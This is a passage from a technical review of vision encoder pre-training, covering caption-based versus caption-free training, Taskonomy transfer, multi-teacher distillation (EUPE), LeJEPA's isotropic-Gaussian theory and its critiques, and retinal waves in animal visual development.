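The additions especially improved information about location. On a test of finding the object a phrase refers to, accuracy rose from 67.3% for SigLIP to 86.0% for a SigLIP 2 encoder of the same size. An earlier encoder trained with the decoder's tasks reached 88.3%, so these tasks probably explain most of the gain. Segmentation on ADE20k improved less, from 37.6 to 41.8, and the error in indoor depth estimates fell from 0.576 to 0.493 metres.

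Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, found that matching images with captions can produce good features for many tasks without such additions, but not in the encoder's last layer. They trained on 5.4 billion image-text pairs, then on 22 million videos with machine-written captions, and tested the features at each layer. Some middle layers matched or nearly matched DINOv2 on spatial tasks and a leading caption-writing encoder on language tasks. Performance on most tasks fell sharply towards the end of the network.

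The largest encoder has 50 layers. When Bolya and colleagues connected a language model to layer 47 instead of layer 50, the language model's average score on questions about documents and charts rose from 56.6 to 65.9, while its captioning score fell slightly, from 116.7 to 115.7. The last layers seem to turn general features into a summary suited to matching captions. Yang and colleagues suspected something similar in masked autoencoders.

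This weakens the argument that caption training must discard whatever captions leave out. The training loss applies only to the final output, and to recognise a dog the network may first have to work out shapes and positions that no caption describes. But matching captions better did not always improve these intermediate features. In a smaller encoder, larger batches and a different optimiser improved caption matching but not object detection from the best layer, while changing the image resolution during training improved detection considerably.

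They also flipped images at random without changing the captions, and the encoder learned to read mirrored writing. When they mirrored images containing text, its score at matching captions to those images fell only from 78.8 to 78.7, while SigLIP 2's fell from 78.8 to 76.9. But if a caption says that a dog is facing left, random flipping makes the caption wrong half of the time, which removes a reason to encode direction.

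Bolya and colleagues trained the encoder further to make the intermediate features available at the output. They trained one version with a language model on 70 million examples, including documents, charts and videos, and another on spatial tasks. Including the original, this gave them three encoders, so users still have to know the kind of task in advance to choose between them.

### The same images with and without captions

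Most comparisons between caption-trained and caption-free encoders use encoders that were also trained on different images. Fan and colleagues removed this difference by training both kinds on the same 2 billion web images from the MetaCLIP collection. One series of encoders learned from images and captions using CLIP's method, and the other learned from the images alone using DINOv2's. Each encoder then stayed frozen while a language model learned to answer questions from its features. The study used 16 sets of questions in four groups.

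| Questions | 1 billion weights, images only | 1 billion weights, captions | 7 billion weights, images only | 7 billion weights, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 sets | 49.0 | 52.3 | 53.9 | 53.0 |
| Text and charts | 23.3 | 36.5 | 31.4 | 35.3 |
| Visual detail and space | 55.6 | 54.2 | 61.5 | 55.4 |

The caption-trained encoders barely improved with size, whereas the caption-free ones improved steadily and overtook them at 5 billion weights. The exact size at which they overtook is uncertain, because scores on one set of mathematical questions varied between 11.8 and 20.1 across caption-trained encoders of different sizes, in no clear order, which is enough to move the overall average by half a point. The six-point difference on visual detail is more convincing.

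Captions helped most clearly on text and charts, but choosing the right images could make up for not having them. Fan and colleagues used a small multimodal model to pick out images with charts, tables or documents, which were 1.3% of the total. They trained a caption-free encoder with 2 billion weights on only these images, repeating them to keep the amount of training the same. Its score on text and charts rose from 26.8 to 40.4, but its score on general questions fell from 72.8 to 70.7. An encoder trained with captions on the full collection scored 36.1 on text and charts.

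An encoder trained without captions can still support a model that answers questions, but this does not show that it can do without human judgements about what matters. MetaCLIP's makers select images by the text that accompanies them, so captions still influenced which images the caption-free encoders were trained on. The language model also needed millions of examples to learn to use the encoders' features.

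Extending the largest caption-free encoder's training from 2 billion to 8 billion images seen raised its score on text and charts from 31.4 to 39.4, but segmentation with a linear head fell from 49.1 to 42.1 and the depth error rose from 0.380 to 0.491 metres. DINOv3's developers saw a similar decline in dense features and added Gram anchoring to prevent it.

### Measuring which tasks share information

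Captions reflect whatever people happened to write. A more deliberate approach is to choose a set of tasks, collect labels for all of them and measure how useful the features learned for each task are for the others. In *Taskonomy*, Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2018) did this for 26 tasks, including finding edges, estimating depth and classifying scenes. They assembled 4 million indoor images from about 600 buildings and labeled every image for every task. They calculated many of the labels from 3D models of the buildings and obtained others from existing networks.

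They first trained a separate network for each task. To test transfer from one task to another, they froze the first task's encoder and trained a small head on its features to do the second task. The head had two layers and was trained on at most 16,000 images, compared with 120,000 for the original networks. As with a linear probe, these limits mean the test measures what is easy to read from the features.

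Errors on different tasks have different units, so Zamir and colleagues compared encoders by counting the test images on which each did better. For example, if features from encoder A give better depth estimates than those from encoder B on 75% of the images, A counts as three times as good as B. If there are no other candidates, their scores are 0.75 and 0.25. With more candidates, Zamir and colleagues put all these ratios in a matrix and took the scores from its principal eigenvector, which combines the pairwise results into one ranking.

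An optimisation program then selects which tasks to label in full and which encoders to reuse for the rest, given a limit on the number of fully labelled tasks. For one set of ten tasks, this reduced the labelled data needed by about two thirds with little loss of performance. Some relationships between tasks were unexpected. For example, features trained on surface normals (the direction each surface faces) were more useful for depth than features trained on depth were for normals, even though normals can be calculated from a depth map.

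The measurements took about 3,000 transfers and 47,886 hours of GPU time. *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning* (2019) proposes a substitute that takes less computation, comparing the trained encoders' features directly without training new heads. Zamir and colleagues' ranking of tasks agreed well with results on ImageNet (a rank correlation of 0.82), so it was not specific to the buildings in their dataset. They acknowledge that they chose from tasks that people commonly define, and that the results extend to other tasks only if the 26 are a good sample.

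### Choosing a few features to cover many tasks

In *Mid-Level Visual Representations Improve Generalization and Sample Efficiency for Learning Visuomotor Policies*, Sax, Emi and colleagues (2018) used 20 of these encoders to guide simulated robots. Depth features worked well for exploring a building and object-classification features for finding a wooden crate, but neither worked well for the other task. No single encoder was best for every task, but using all 20 would make the robot's controller slower to train.

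They therefore look for a small set that contains something similar to whichever features a future task needs most. A set is a *δ-cover* if every candidate lies within distance δ of some member, with distances based on Taskonomy's transfer results. For a given set size, they want the smallest possible δ.

Suppose there are four candidates, with these invented distances:

| | Depth | Surface normals | Edges | Objects |
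|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Surface normals | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Edges | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Objects | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0 |

If there is room for two, the method chooses surface normals and objects. Depth is then 0.2 from the nearer of the two and edges are 0.4 away, so δ is 0.4. With depth and objects, surface normals are 0.2 away but edges are 0.6 away, so δ is 0.6. Every other pair also gives 0.6 or more.

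Sax and colleagues' program fixes δ and finds the smallest set of features that covers everything. Here, that set has three features at δ = 0.3 and two at δ = 0.4. The program then searches over δ until the set has the desired size, which takes less than five seconds for the real candidates.

This is an unusually explicit answer to what to keep for unknown tasks. It protects against a bad choice only if the best features for the future task are among the candidates. It also doesn't account for how likely each task is. Suppose we add a fifth candidate at a distance of 1 from all the others. The best pair is then the new candidate and surface normals, so the object features are dropped even if almost every future task needs them.

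A follow-up, *Learning to Navigate Using Mid-Level Visual Priors* (2019), reports that sets chosen by such a program outperformed the leading alternatives with about a tenth of the data. In *Situational Fusion of Visual Representation for Visual Navigation*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2019) instead kept all 25 Taskonomy encoders and let the robot's controller weight them differently from moment to moment. They penalised it for giving large weights to two encoders that Taskonomy had found closely related. *GPPF* (2022) trained a single network on labels for eight tasks at once, then tested the result on 22 others.

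### Merging several encoders into one

By 2025, strong encoders existed for different kinds of task, but running several of them on every image takes a lot of compute. AM-RADIO (2024) trained one student encoder to reproduce the features of three teachers: CLIP, DINOv2 and the segmentation model SAM. Its successor, RADIOv2.5, dealt with problems such as one teacher dominating the others. In *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder*, Zhu, Suri and colleagues found that this approach worked well for large students but less well for encoders small enough to run on a phone or a pair of glasses. They published their own version, EUPE, in March 2026. The table compares frozen encoders of about 86 million weights.

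| Encoder | ImageNet, no labelled examples | Questions about text in images | Segmentation (ADE20k) | Indoor depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | 78.4% | 50.8 | 37.4 | 0.641 m |
| SigLIP 2 | 78.2% | 51.6 | 41.6 | 0.512 m |
| DINOv3 | not possible | 42.7 | 51.8 | 0.373 m |
| RADIOv2.5 | 74.6% | 47.0 | 49.0 | 0.435 m |
| EUPE | 79.7% | 50.4 | 52.4 | 0.391 m |

The top three rows show why the teachers had to be specialists. The caption-trained encoders scored about eight points higher than DINOv3 on questions about text but at least ten points lower on segmentation.

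EUPE's training has three stages. In the first, an intermediate encoder with 1.9 billion weights learns from three teachers: Perception Encoder, the version of Perception Encoder trained with a language model, and DINOv3. In the second, the small encoder learns from the intermediate one on images of 256 by 256 pixels. In the third, the small encoder learns from it again, for a shorter time and on images of three sizes.

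At every stage, small adapter networks translate the student's features into the format of each teacher's. The loss for a teacher is

L = (1 − cos_image) + 0.9 (1 − cos_patch) + 0.1 D_patch

Each cos is the cosine similarity between the student's translated features and the teacher's, either for the whole image or averaged over patches, and D is a smoothed absolute difference. Zhu and colleagues first rescale each teacher's features to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 so that the teacher with the largest feature values doesn't dominate.

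They argue that small encoders lack the capacity to reconcile several teachers, and that the large intermediate encoder does this for them. Their measurements support this only in part. Learning directly from the three teachers at a fixed image size gave a segmentation score of 41.9. Adding the intermediate encoder raised it to 43.3, and adding the stage with several image sizes raised it to 52.4. They did not test several image sizes without the intermediate encoder, so most of the improvement in segmentation may not depend on that encoder. On questions about text, the two additions contributed more equally, raising the score from 46.8 to 48.3 and then to 50.4.

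EUPE still trails the best specialist of its size on four of the 11 benchmarks, including indoor depth and questions about text, though by small margins. A version with 21 million weights trails on seven. It scores 44.1 on questions about text, compared with 47.0 for a Perception Encoder of that size, and its depth error is 0.455 metres, compared with 0.404 for DINOv3. This fits Stiles and Wornell's finding that generalists do worse when there is little room for information. A larger intermediate encoder, with 7 billion weights, didn't solve the problem. It was better on most benchmarks itself, but the 86-million-weight student trained from it dropped to 48.5 on questions about text.

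Choosing the teachers also means choosing which tasks to favour. Zhu and colleagues began with Perception Encoder and DINOv3, saw that the student was weak on questions about text, and looked for a third teacher to fix this. SigLIP 2 is good at such questions, but adding it lowered the student's score from 48.6 to 44.8, perhaps because its features did not combine well with those of Perception Encoder, which was also trained on captions. Adding the language-model version of Perception Encoder instead raised the score to 50.4. But it increased the intermediate encoder's depth error from 0.332 to 0.390 metres, so a developer who cared mainly about depth would have been better off with two teachers.

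## Preparing features for tasks that are not yet known

EUPE's developers chose its teachers with particular benchmarks in mind. Some researchers have tried to avoid such choices by modeling the future task as unknown or random, then calculating which features would serve it best.

### Why unequal spread harms a linear probe

Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, asked how an encoder's features should be distributed if nobody knows the downstream task. They began with a linear probe trained by ridge regression. Let Z be a table with one row of features per training image, y the list of correct answers and β the probe's weights. Ridge regression picks the weights that minimise

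‖y − Zβ‖² + λ‖β‖²

The first term is the squared error on the training images. The second penalizes large weights, which helps keep the probe from fitting noise when there are few examples. The coefficient λ sets the strength of this penalty.

Suppose there are 100 training images and two uncorrelated features centred on zero. In one version, the features are *isotropic*, meaning they have the same spread in every direction, and the squared values of each feature add up to 100 over the training images. In the other version, the squared values add up to 180 for the first feature and 20 for the second. The two versions contain the same information and differ only in the scale of each feature.

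If the correct answer depends on a single feature whose squares add up to s, the probe on average finds a fraction s/(s + λ) of the right weight. The missing part, λ/(s + λ), is the bias. With λ = 20 the results are as follows:

| Sums of squares | Weight missing, task uses first feature | Weight missing, task uses second feature |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 17% | 17% |
| 180 and 20 | 10% | 50% |

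The uneven features are better for a task that depends on the first feature, but much worse for one that depends on the second. More generally, Balestriero and LeCun show in their first lemma that whenever the spread is unequal, the bias for some task is larger than it would be with equal spread.

The second lemma concerns label noise. Without the penalty, the total variance of the fitted weights is σ²(1/s₁ + 1/s₂), where σ² is the noise variance. For a fixed sum s₁ + s₂, this total variance is smallest when s₁ and s₂ are equal. It is 0.020σ² for the even features and 0.056σ² for the uneven ones.

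This lemma matters mainly when large weights are penalized. Without a penalty, doubling a feature halves its weight and leaves every prediction unchanged, so unequal spread makes the weights less certain but not the predictions. With a penalty, the predictions get worse, because a feature that varies little needs a large weight to have much effect.

### Why a Gaussian

For a linear probe, only the spread matters. To determine the shape of the distribution as well, Balestriero and LeCun considered probes that average the labels of nearby training images. If the features are denser on one side of a new image than on the other, more of its neighbours come from the dense side and pull the average towards their labels. The steepness of log p, where p is the density of the features, measures this imbalance. Its mean square over all images is

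J(p) = ∫ ‖∇ log p(z)‖² p(z) dz

Averaged over tasks, the part of the probe's squared bias that depends on the distribution of features is proportional to J(p). If the features have variances v₁ to v_K along K perpendicular, uncorrelated directions, then

J(p) ≥ 1/v₁ + 1/v₂ + … + 1/v_K

and only a Gaussian reaches this minimum. With the total variance fixed, the sum on the right is smallest when all the variances are equal. For variances of 1 and 1 it is 2, and for 1.8 and 0.2 it is 5.6. The best distribution is therefore an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud that looks the same from every direction. For probes that give closer images more weight, the theorem gives an upper bound on the bias for the worst task in a certain class, and the same distribution minimises that bound.

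Averaging over tasks requires an assumption about which tasks are likely, and Balestriero and LeCun state theirs in an appendix. A task's correct answer changes at some rate in each direction of feature space. They assume that the squared rate, averaged over all tasks, is the same in every direction. Their result treats all directions equally because of this assumption.

Whether a Gaussian is the best shape depends more on the details of the analysis. *SPHERE-JEPA* (2026) considers the worst task in a given class and proves that features spread uniformly over the surface of a sphere are optimal for a linear probe, a nearest-neighbour probe and one type of kernel probe. The LeJEPA theorem does not compare the Gaussian with such features, because it assumes a smooth density throughout feature space, which features on a surface do not have. In practice the two targets are similar, because a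 standard Gaussian with 256 features puts most images close to the surface of a sphere, at a distance of about 16 from the centre, give or take 0.7.

### SIGReg

Testing directly whether a cloud of points in hundreds of dimensions is Gaussian takes a lot of computation, so *Sketched Isotropic Gaussian Regularization*, or SIGReg, tests many one-dimensional projections of the cloud instead. At each training step, the program draws random directions. For each direction a, it projects every image's features z onto a, giving one number a·z per image, and compares the distribution of these numbers with a standard normal curve. A theorem guarantees that if the projections match this curve in every direction, the whole cloud follows a standard Gaussian distribution.

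The comparison uses the average of e^(i t a·z) over the N images in the batch, written φ(t). For a standard normal curve this average is e^(−t²/2), so the penalty for direction a is

T(a) = N ∫ |φ(t) − e^(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt

where w(t) is a weight that fades for large t. SIGReg averages this penalty over all the directions.

Suppose two Gaussian features have variances of 1.8 and 0.2. At t = 1, the target value is e^(−0.5), or 0.61. Projecting onto the first feature gives e^(−0.9), or 0.41, and projecting onto the second gives e^(−0.1), or 0.90, so SIGReg penalises both. But projecting onto the direction halfway between them gives a variance of 1, which matches the target. Checking a single direction can therefore miss the problem, so SIGReg uses many (Balestriero and LeCun recommend 1,024) and draws new ones at every step.

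If the encoder collapsed to zero features for every image, φ(t) would equal 1 for all t and the penalty would be large. LeJEPA therefore doesn't need DINO's teacher network. Its loss puts a weight of 0.95 on matching different crops of the same image and 0.05 on SIGReg. Checking only the mean and variance of each projection would give VICReg, an earlier method, but features arranged in an X can have the right means and variances without being Gaussian.

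LeJEPA, pre-trained on ImageNet and tested with a linear probe on the frozen encoder, reached 79% accuracy with ViT-H/14, a vision transformer with more than 600 million weights. I-JEPA, which unlike LeJEPA uses a slowly changing copy of the encoder, scored 79.3% with the same architecture. LeJEPA's training loss also predicts accuracy well. Across many runs, the rank correlation between the two was about 0.85, and almost 0.99 after an adjustment for the weight on SIGReg. Developers can therefore use the loss to choose between models without labels, although the correlations were measured only for classification accuracy.

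### What equal spread does not decide

The two lemmas compare sets of features that contain the same information, so they don't help decide whether to keep colour or position. In LeJEPA, as in DINO, what the features keep depends mainly on the choice of views. With four views per image, using two large crops instead of one raised a ViT-L encoder's ImageNet accuracy from 53.1% to 72.3%. Across different settings of the SIGReg test, accuracy ranged only from 71.8% to 75.0%.

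Equal spread also gives some content more weight than other content. If 200 of an encoder's 256 directions describe the background and 56 describe the main object, and every direction has the same variance, the background accounts for 78% of the total variance. A task that depends equally on all directions would then depend mostly on the background. Treating all directions equally favors different content in different encoders, because the encoder determines what the directions represent.

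### The worst task and the natural ones

Das and Chaudhari (2026) object in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that the bias argument holds only for the worst possible task. They argue that natural tasks have structure and can benefit from unequal spread. In the example with two features, the uneven version has the smaller average bias if more than five in six tasks depend on the first feature.

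Equal spread is the best choice for more than the worst task. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) proves that it also minimises the bias summed over all directions. In the example, the average over the two tasks is 17% for the even features and 30% for the uneven ones. Equal spread is therefore best both for guarding against the worst task and for handling tasks that are expected to be spread evenly. It is no longer best when tasks favour some directions and the encoder's maker knows which.

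Bai, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *MM-LeJEPA*, show how to use such knowledge. They rewrite the LeJEPA theorem with a table W of how strongly tasks depend on each direction and on each pair of directions. If tasks depend on two directions separately, with weights w₁ and w₂, the quantity to minimise for Gaussian features is

w₁/v₁ + w₂/v₂

With the total variance fixed, the best variances are proportional to the square roots of the weights. If the first direction has four times the weight of the second, it should have twice the variance. Equal weights give equal variances, as in LeJEPA.

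Bai and colleagues apply this to video with sound, using one encoder for the picture and another for the audio. A dog's bark is both audible and visible, so a task about barking can use both encoders, while the colour of the dog's collar appears only in the picture. If some tasks use shared information, the best distribution is a Gaussian in which the audio and video features are correlated, whereas LeJEPA's target would force the correlation to zero. The right amount of correlation depends on how much future tasks will rely on shared information. Nobody knows this before pre-training, so Bai and colleagues leave the amount of correlation as a setting to be chosen.

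The same kind of weighting affects which features an encoder should keep when it can't keep them all. *Sharp Regret Bounds and a Task-Covariance Correction for Spectral Representation Learning* (2026) studies features learned from pairs of views. A feature's value for a linear probe is its strength, a measure of how strongly the views share it, multiplied by the weight that tasks give it. Suppose one feature has a strength of 0.8 and a task weight of 1, and another has a strength of 0.4 and a task weight of 3. Their values are 0.8 and 1.2, so an encoder with room for one should keep the second. Standard methods would keep the first, which is optimal if all task weights are equal.

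The loss from assuming equal weights depends on how far the true weights are from equal. In the ridge example, equal spread raises the bias on the favoured task from 10% to 17% but lowers it on the other from 50% to 17%. Equal spread therefore protects somebody who knows little about future tasks from a large bias on one of them, while adding fairly little bias on another.

### Whether SIGReg produces isotropic features

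Das and Chaudhari's second objection is that SIGReg does not reliably achieve its aim. They made batches of 256 points with 64 features each, confined the points to 48 of the 64 dimensions, and then adjusted them to make SIGReg as low as possible. All of these partly collapsed batches passed the test at the usual 5% level and scored better than any genuine Gaussian sample. Even when the points used only 32 dimensions, 90% of the batches passed.

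The test can miss the collapse because a random direction mixes all 64 features, which hides most of the gap. When 48 dimensions are in use, the variance of the projections differs between directions, with a standard deviation of about 0.10. But even for a true Gaussian, a variance estimated from 256 points has a standard deviation of about 0.09 by chance. Neither number depends on how many directions the program tries, so trying more doesn't help. Larger batches reduce the chance variation, which falls to about 0.04 with 1,024 points, and the test then rejects the collapsed batches. The problem gets worse with more features. With 256 features, batches with three quarters of their dimensions collapsed can pass.

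These batches were designed to fool the test, so Das and Chaudhari also measured trained encoders. The *participation ratio* estimates how many directions a set of features effectively uses:

PR = (v₁ + … + v_K)² / (v₁² + … + v_K²)

The participation ratio is 2 for variances of 1 and 1, and 1.2 for variances of 1.8 and 0.2. For an encoder with 64 outputs trained with SIGReg on TinyImageNet, it was 22.6 after 40 passes through the data and 40.0 after 200. Perfectly isotropic features would have a ratio of 64.

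### Length and direction

Das and Chaudhari's third objection is that an exact Gaussian is the wrong target for this kind of training. An image's features have a length (the distance from the centre) and a direction. In an isotropic Gaussian, the lengths follow a known distribution, the directions are uniform over the sphere, and length is independent of direction. The part of LeJEPA's loss that matches views conflicts with this independence.

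If all views of an image have features of the same length ρ, that image's contribution to the matching loss is proportional to ρ²D, where D measures how much the directions of its views disagree. Suppose a clear photograph has D = 0.1, an ambiguous one has D = 0.4, and the available lengths are 1 and 2. Giving the ambiguous photograph the shorter length produces a loss of 1² × 0.4 + 2² × 0.1 = 0.8, while giving it the longer length produces a loss of 1.7. Training therefore tends to give ambiguous images shorter features. Since the features of ambiguous images tend to point in directions between classes, length comes to depend on direction.

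Das and Chaudhari replaced SIGReg with separate penalties for the lengths and the directions. To check the directions, they compare every pair of images in a batch, which exposes the collapsed batches that SIGReg missed. They trained encoders on 100 ImageNet categories with and without a third penalty that enforces independence:

| Regulariser | Linear-probe accuracy | Dependence between length and direction |
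|---|---|---|
| SIGReg | 78.92% | 86.8 |
| Length, direction and independence | 79.98% | 18.7 |
| Length and direction only | 81.00% | 114.7 |

Averaged over three runs, enforcing the Gaussian more strictly than SIGReg does improved results by about one point, and dropping the independence requirement added about one more.

The dependence is useful because a feature's length indicates how clear the image is. For one encoder trained without the independence penalty, the linear probe correctly classified 76.7% of all ImageNet validation images, but 91.8% of the tenth of images with the longest features.

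The final method, PolarReg, keeps the penalties on length and direction but reformulates them so that the same settings work for different batch sizes and numbers of features. It reached 82.42% on the 100 categories. On the full ImageNet, after 100 passes through the data, a medium-sized encoder (ViT-B) scored 75.5% with PolarReg and 72.1% with LeJEPA. For a larger encoder (ViT-L), the scores were 77.2% and 75.6%. After 400 passes, the larger encoder reached 78.8% with PolarReg, compared with 77.0% for VISReg, a variant of LeJEPA. PolarReg had matched VISReg's final score after 86 passes.

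Methods with less theory behind them still perform better. In Das and Chaudhari's own comparison, DINO scores 78.2% and iBOT 79.8% with a ViT-B after 400 passes, while PolarReg scores 76.7%.

### What remains of the LeJEPA theorem

Das and Chaudhari's method aims for equal spread, although their paper's title suggests that equal spread is a mistake. They prove that if the lengths have the right distribution and the directions are uniform, the mean square of the features along any direction is within 2/√K of 1, where K is the number of features, however length and direction are related. With 256 features, it lies between 0.88 and 1.12. Their penalties on length and direction also came closer to equal spread than SIGReg did, with participation ratios of 49 to 53 out of 64.

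So there is still a case for equal spread when a linear probe will be used on an unknown task, and the experiments lend it some support. The Gaussian theorem also still holds under its assumption about tasks. But the theorem covers only the probe, and a target that also makes training harder can produce worse features. Das and Chaudhari suggest that natural tasks benefit from unequal spread, which is plausible, but PolarReg doesn't test this because PolarReg favours no direction.

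Practice also departs from the theorem. LeJEPA and its successors apply their regularisers to the outputs of a projection head, but the linear probe usually uses the encoder's features from before that head. Isotropic outputs don't guarantee that those features are isotropic.

### Giving every task a probability

Patel and Balestriero (2025), in *taskpriors*, describe tasks using images instead of directions in feature space, and use the description mainly to evaluate encoders. They wanted to know an encoder's average performance over all possible tasks, weighted by how likely each task is, whereas developers usually test an encoder on a handful of benchmarks.

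A classification task can be represented as a graph in which every image is a point and an edge joins any two images with the same label, so the names of the classes make no difference. The lowest squared error a linear probe can reach on a set of images provably depends on the labels only through this graph.

To give each graph a probability, they start from a *kernel*, a table K in which K_ij is the similarity of images i and j. Graphs that join similar images are more likely. With a temperature T, which works much as it does in InfoNCE, each edge is present, independently of the others, with probability

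P(edge) = σ(K_ij/T), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) as in SigLIP's loss

The encoder under test has its own table of similarities, M. Its score on a task is the sum of M_ij over the graph's edges, which is high if the encoder gives similar features to images with the same label. Because the edges are independent, the mean and variance of the score over all graphs have simple formulas:

mean = Σ M_ij σ(K_ij/T)

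variance = Σ M_ij² σ(K_ij/T) (1 − σ(K_ij/T))

No one has to collect labels or train a probe to calculate them.

### An example with four images

Suppose we have four pictures, of an orange cat, a white dog, an orange truck and a white van. The kernel comes from a network that groups images by kind, and T = 0.5. One encoder under test also groups them by kind, and another groups them by colour.

| Pair | Kernel K | P(edge) | M, grouped by kind | M, grouped by colour |
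|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.6 | 77% | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Truck and van | 0.6 | 77% | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Cat and truck | −0.8 | 17% | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| Dog and van | −0.8 | 17% | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| Cat and van | −0.8 | 17% | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Dog and truck | −0.8 | 17% | −0.8 | −0.8 |

With each pair counted once, the encoder that groups by kind has a mean score of 2 × 0.6 × 0.77 − 4 × 0.8 × 0.17 = 0.38. The encoder that groups by colour has a mean score of −1.30. The variances are nearly the same, at 0.49 and 0.51.

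The formulas include many graphs that no classification task could produce. For example, the cat and dog might share a label, and the dog and van might share a label, but the cat and van might not. The six possible edges between four images allow 64 graphs, and only 15 of them correspond to a way of sorting the images into classes.

To obtain genuine tasks, Patel and Balestriero label images one at a time, favouring the class whose existing members are most similar to the new image. In an example with two classes, if an image of a cat is in class A, an image of a dog has a 77% chance of joining it. If it does, an image of a truck has a 96% chance of going into class B.

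They generated two-class tasks in this way from a collection of ImageNet pictures and trained linear probes for 33 encoders. Encoders with higher average accuracy also tended to perform more consistently across tasks. The scores from the formulas correlated with the probes' accuracy, though not perfectly.

### Where the kernel comes from

The result depends on a table of similarities that someone has to supply. In the main experiments, the table came from EfficientNet-B5, an already trained network. When Patel and Balestriero ranked encoders with the formulas, EfficientNet did best, ahead of more modern vision transformers. This is poor evidence that EfficientNet is the best of them for general use, though it may be, because the ranking treats tasks as likely when they suit an EfficientNet.

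The choice of kernel can change which encoder scores higher on the four images. If the kernel comes from the network that groups by colour, the two encoders' scores swap exactly, and the encoder that groups by colour gets 0.38 while the other gets −1.30.

Changing the temperature doesn't remove the dependence. At a very high temperature, every edge has a probability of 50% and both encoders score −1. This is the same tie as in the eight-image example, where no code was better than any other over all labellings. Lowering the temperature breaks the tie only by giving the kernel's similarities more weight.

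Patel and Balestriero also suggest a kernel that needs no trained network. It treats two edited views of the same image as similar and views of different images as dissimilar, which amounts to giving every image its own class. The choice of edits then determines what is assumed to matter. If the edits include recolouring, an orange cat and its blue copy will probably have the same label, so tasks that depend on colour become unlikely.

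Unlike a list of benchmarks, however, a kernel is easy to change, and anyone can check whether doing so changes the ranking. Kernels can also be added together. In the four-image example, adding the tables for kind and colour gives both encoders a score of −0.22. The sum treats kind and colour as equally important, but someone still had to think of including colour.

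## What animal visual systems have before they see

In Patel and Balestriero's method, a person has to supply the kernel that makes some tasks more likely than others. In animals, evolution has shaped the visual system to suit some tasks better than others from the start of life. Organisation that exists before an animal has seen anything is called *innate structure*, and it is the obvious comparison for an encoder that has not yet been trained on its task.

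Mice are born with their eyes shut and open them about two weeks later. By then, according to *The Wiring of Developing Sensory Circuits*, the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, is already well organised. Many of its cells are *orientation-selective*. For example, a cell may respond strongly to a vertical edge and hardly at all to a horizontal one. The cells also form a map of visual space, with neighbouring cells responding to neighbouring parts of the scene, and the inputs from the two eyes have largely separated.

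Visual processing continues through a series of areas beyond the primary visual cortex. A cell's *receptive field* is the part of the scene that can affect its response, and receptive fields generally grow from one area to the next, as they do from layer to layer in a convolutional network. Arcaro and Livingstone (2017) scanned newborn macaques and found this hierarchy of areas already in place, each with its own map of visual space, before any area specialised in faces or scenes.

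### Retinal waves

Chemical markers guide nerve fibres from the retina to roughly the right places in the brain. Much of the fine adjustment depends on *retinal waves*, bursts of activity that sweep across the retina before the eyes work. Biologists have observed them in turtles, chicks, rats, mice, ferrets, cats and monkeys, as *Rules for Shaping Neural Connections in the Developing Brain* notes.

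*A toolbox for navigating and analyzing the spatiotemporal properties of retinal waves* describes three stages of retinal waves in mice. Diffuse waves begin a few days before birth. During roughly the first ten days after birth, slower and more coherent waves cross large parts of the retina about once a minute. Faster waves, which depend on a different chemical messenger, then replace them until the eyes open.

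A retinal wave carries information about position because neighbouring cells fire at nearly the same time. Suppose a brain cell receives fibres from retinal cells A and B, which are neighbours, and from C, which is far away. A wave passes A and B together but reaches C later or not at all. If connections that are active together grow stronger and the others weaken, the brain cell keeps its connections from A and B and loses the one from C. Repeated across the retina, this process sharpens a blurred map. The two eyes mostly produce their waves independently, so the same rule can also separate their inputs.

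To test this, researchers have disrupted retinal waves. Mice that lack part of a receptor needed for the second stage of waves have blurred maps and poorly separated eye inputs. But they also have less retinal activity overall, so the defects may result from too little activity rather than an abnormal pattern. *Spatiotemporal Features of Retinal Waves Instruct the Wiring of the Visual Circuitry* (Arroyo and Feller, 2016) reviews experiments that distinguish these explanations. Raising activity in these mice improved the separation of eye inputs but did not repair the map. Stimulating both eyes at once impaired the separation, while stimulating them at different times did not.

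In another experiment, researchers removed the receptor from the two sides of the retina and left it intact in a central strip. Fibres from the strip formed a normal map, while fibres from the sides of the same retina spread diffusely. This is good evidence that the map depends on neighbouring cells firing together. The rules for separating the two eyes' fibres are less clear, because experiments in ferrets and mice gave different results.

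*Disruption of Cholinergic Retinal Waves Alters Visual Cortex Development and Function* (Burbridge, Ratliff and colleagues, 2024) examined the cortex in the same kind of mouse. In the part of the primary visual cortex that receives signals from the altered retina, waves came 0.83 times a minute and lasted 4.2 seconds, compared with 1.5 times a minute and 16.6 seconds in the unaffected part. This disturbance lasted only days, before the mice could see, but normal vision did not undo its effects. Weeks later, after the eyes had opened, the map of visual space was still abnormal, cells in the affected region had too many excitatory connections, and running boosted visual responses less than usual.

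The waves also seem to prepare the visual system for movement. When an animal moves forward, the scene streams across its retina in a characteristic pattern called optic flow. According to AAAS's *Spontaneous retinal waves simulate optical flow before neonatal mice can see*, Ge and colleagues found that retinal waves in mice flow in this pattern for a short period before the animals can see. *The influence of spontaneous and visual activity* reports experiments in which retinal cells' preferences for particular directions of motion developed normally without visual experience. But in mice without normal second-stage waves, the preference for horizontal motion nearly disappeared. How the waves produce this preference is unknown.

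Some properties depend less on such activity than others. Arroyo and Feller cite a 2015 paper by Hagihara and colleagues whose title states that neuronal activity "is not required for the initial formation and maturation of visual selectivity". Orientation selectivity may therefore rely more on genetically guided wiring than the map does.

Retinal waves make it hard to divide a visual system into innate and learned parts. The waves are a product of genes and need no light, but they change neural connections much as scenes later do. *Innate Visual Learning through Spontaneous Activity Patterns* calls this "innate learning". Like self-supervised pre-training, it needs no labels, but the retina also generates the training data. Researchers have borrowed the idea by pre-training artificial networks on simulated waves.

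### A genome too small to list the connections

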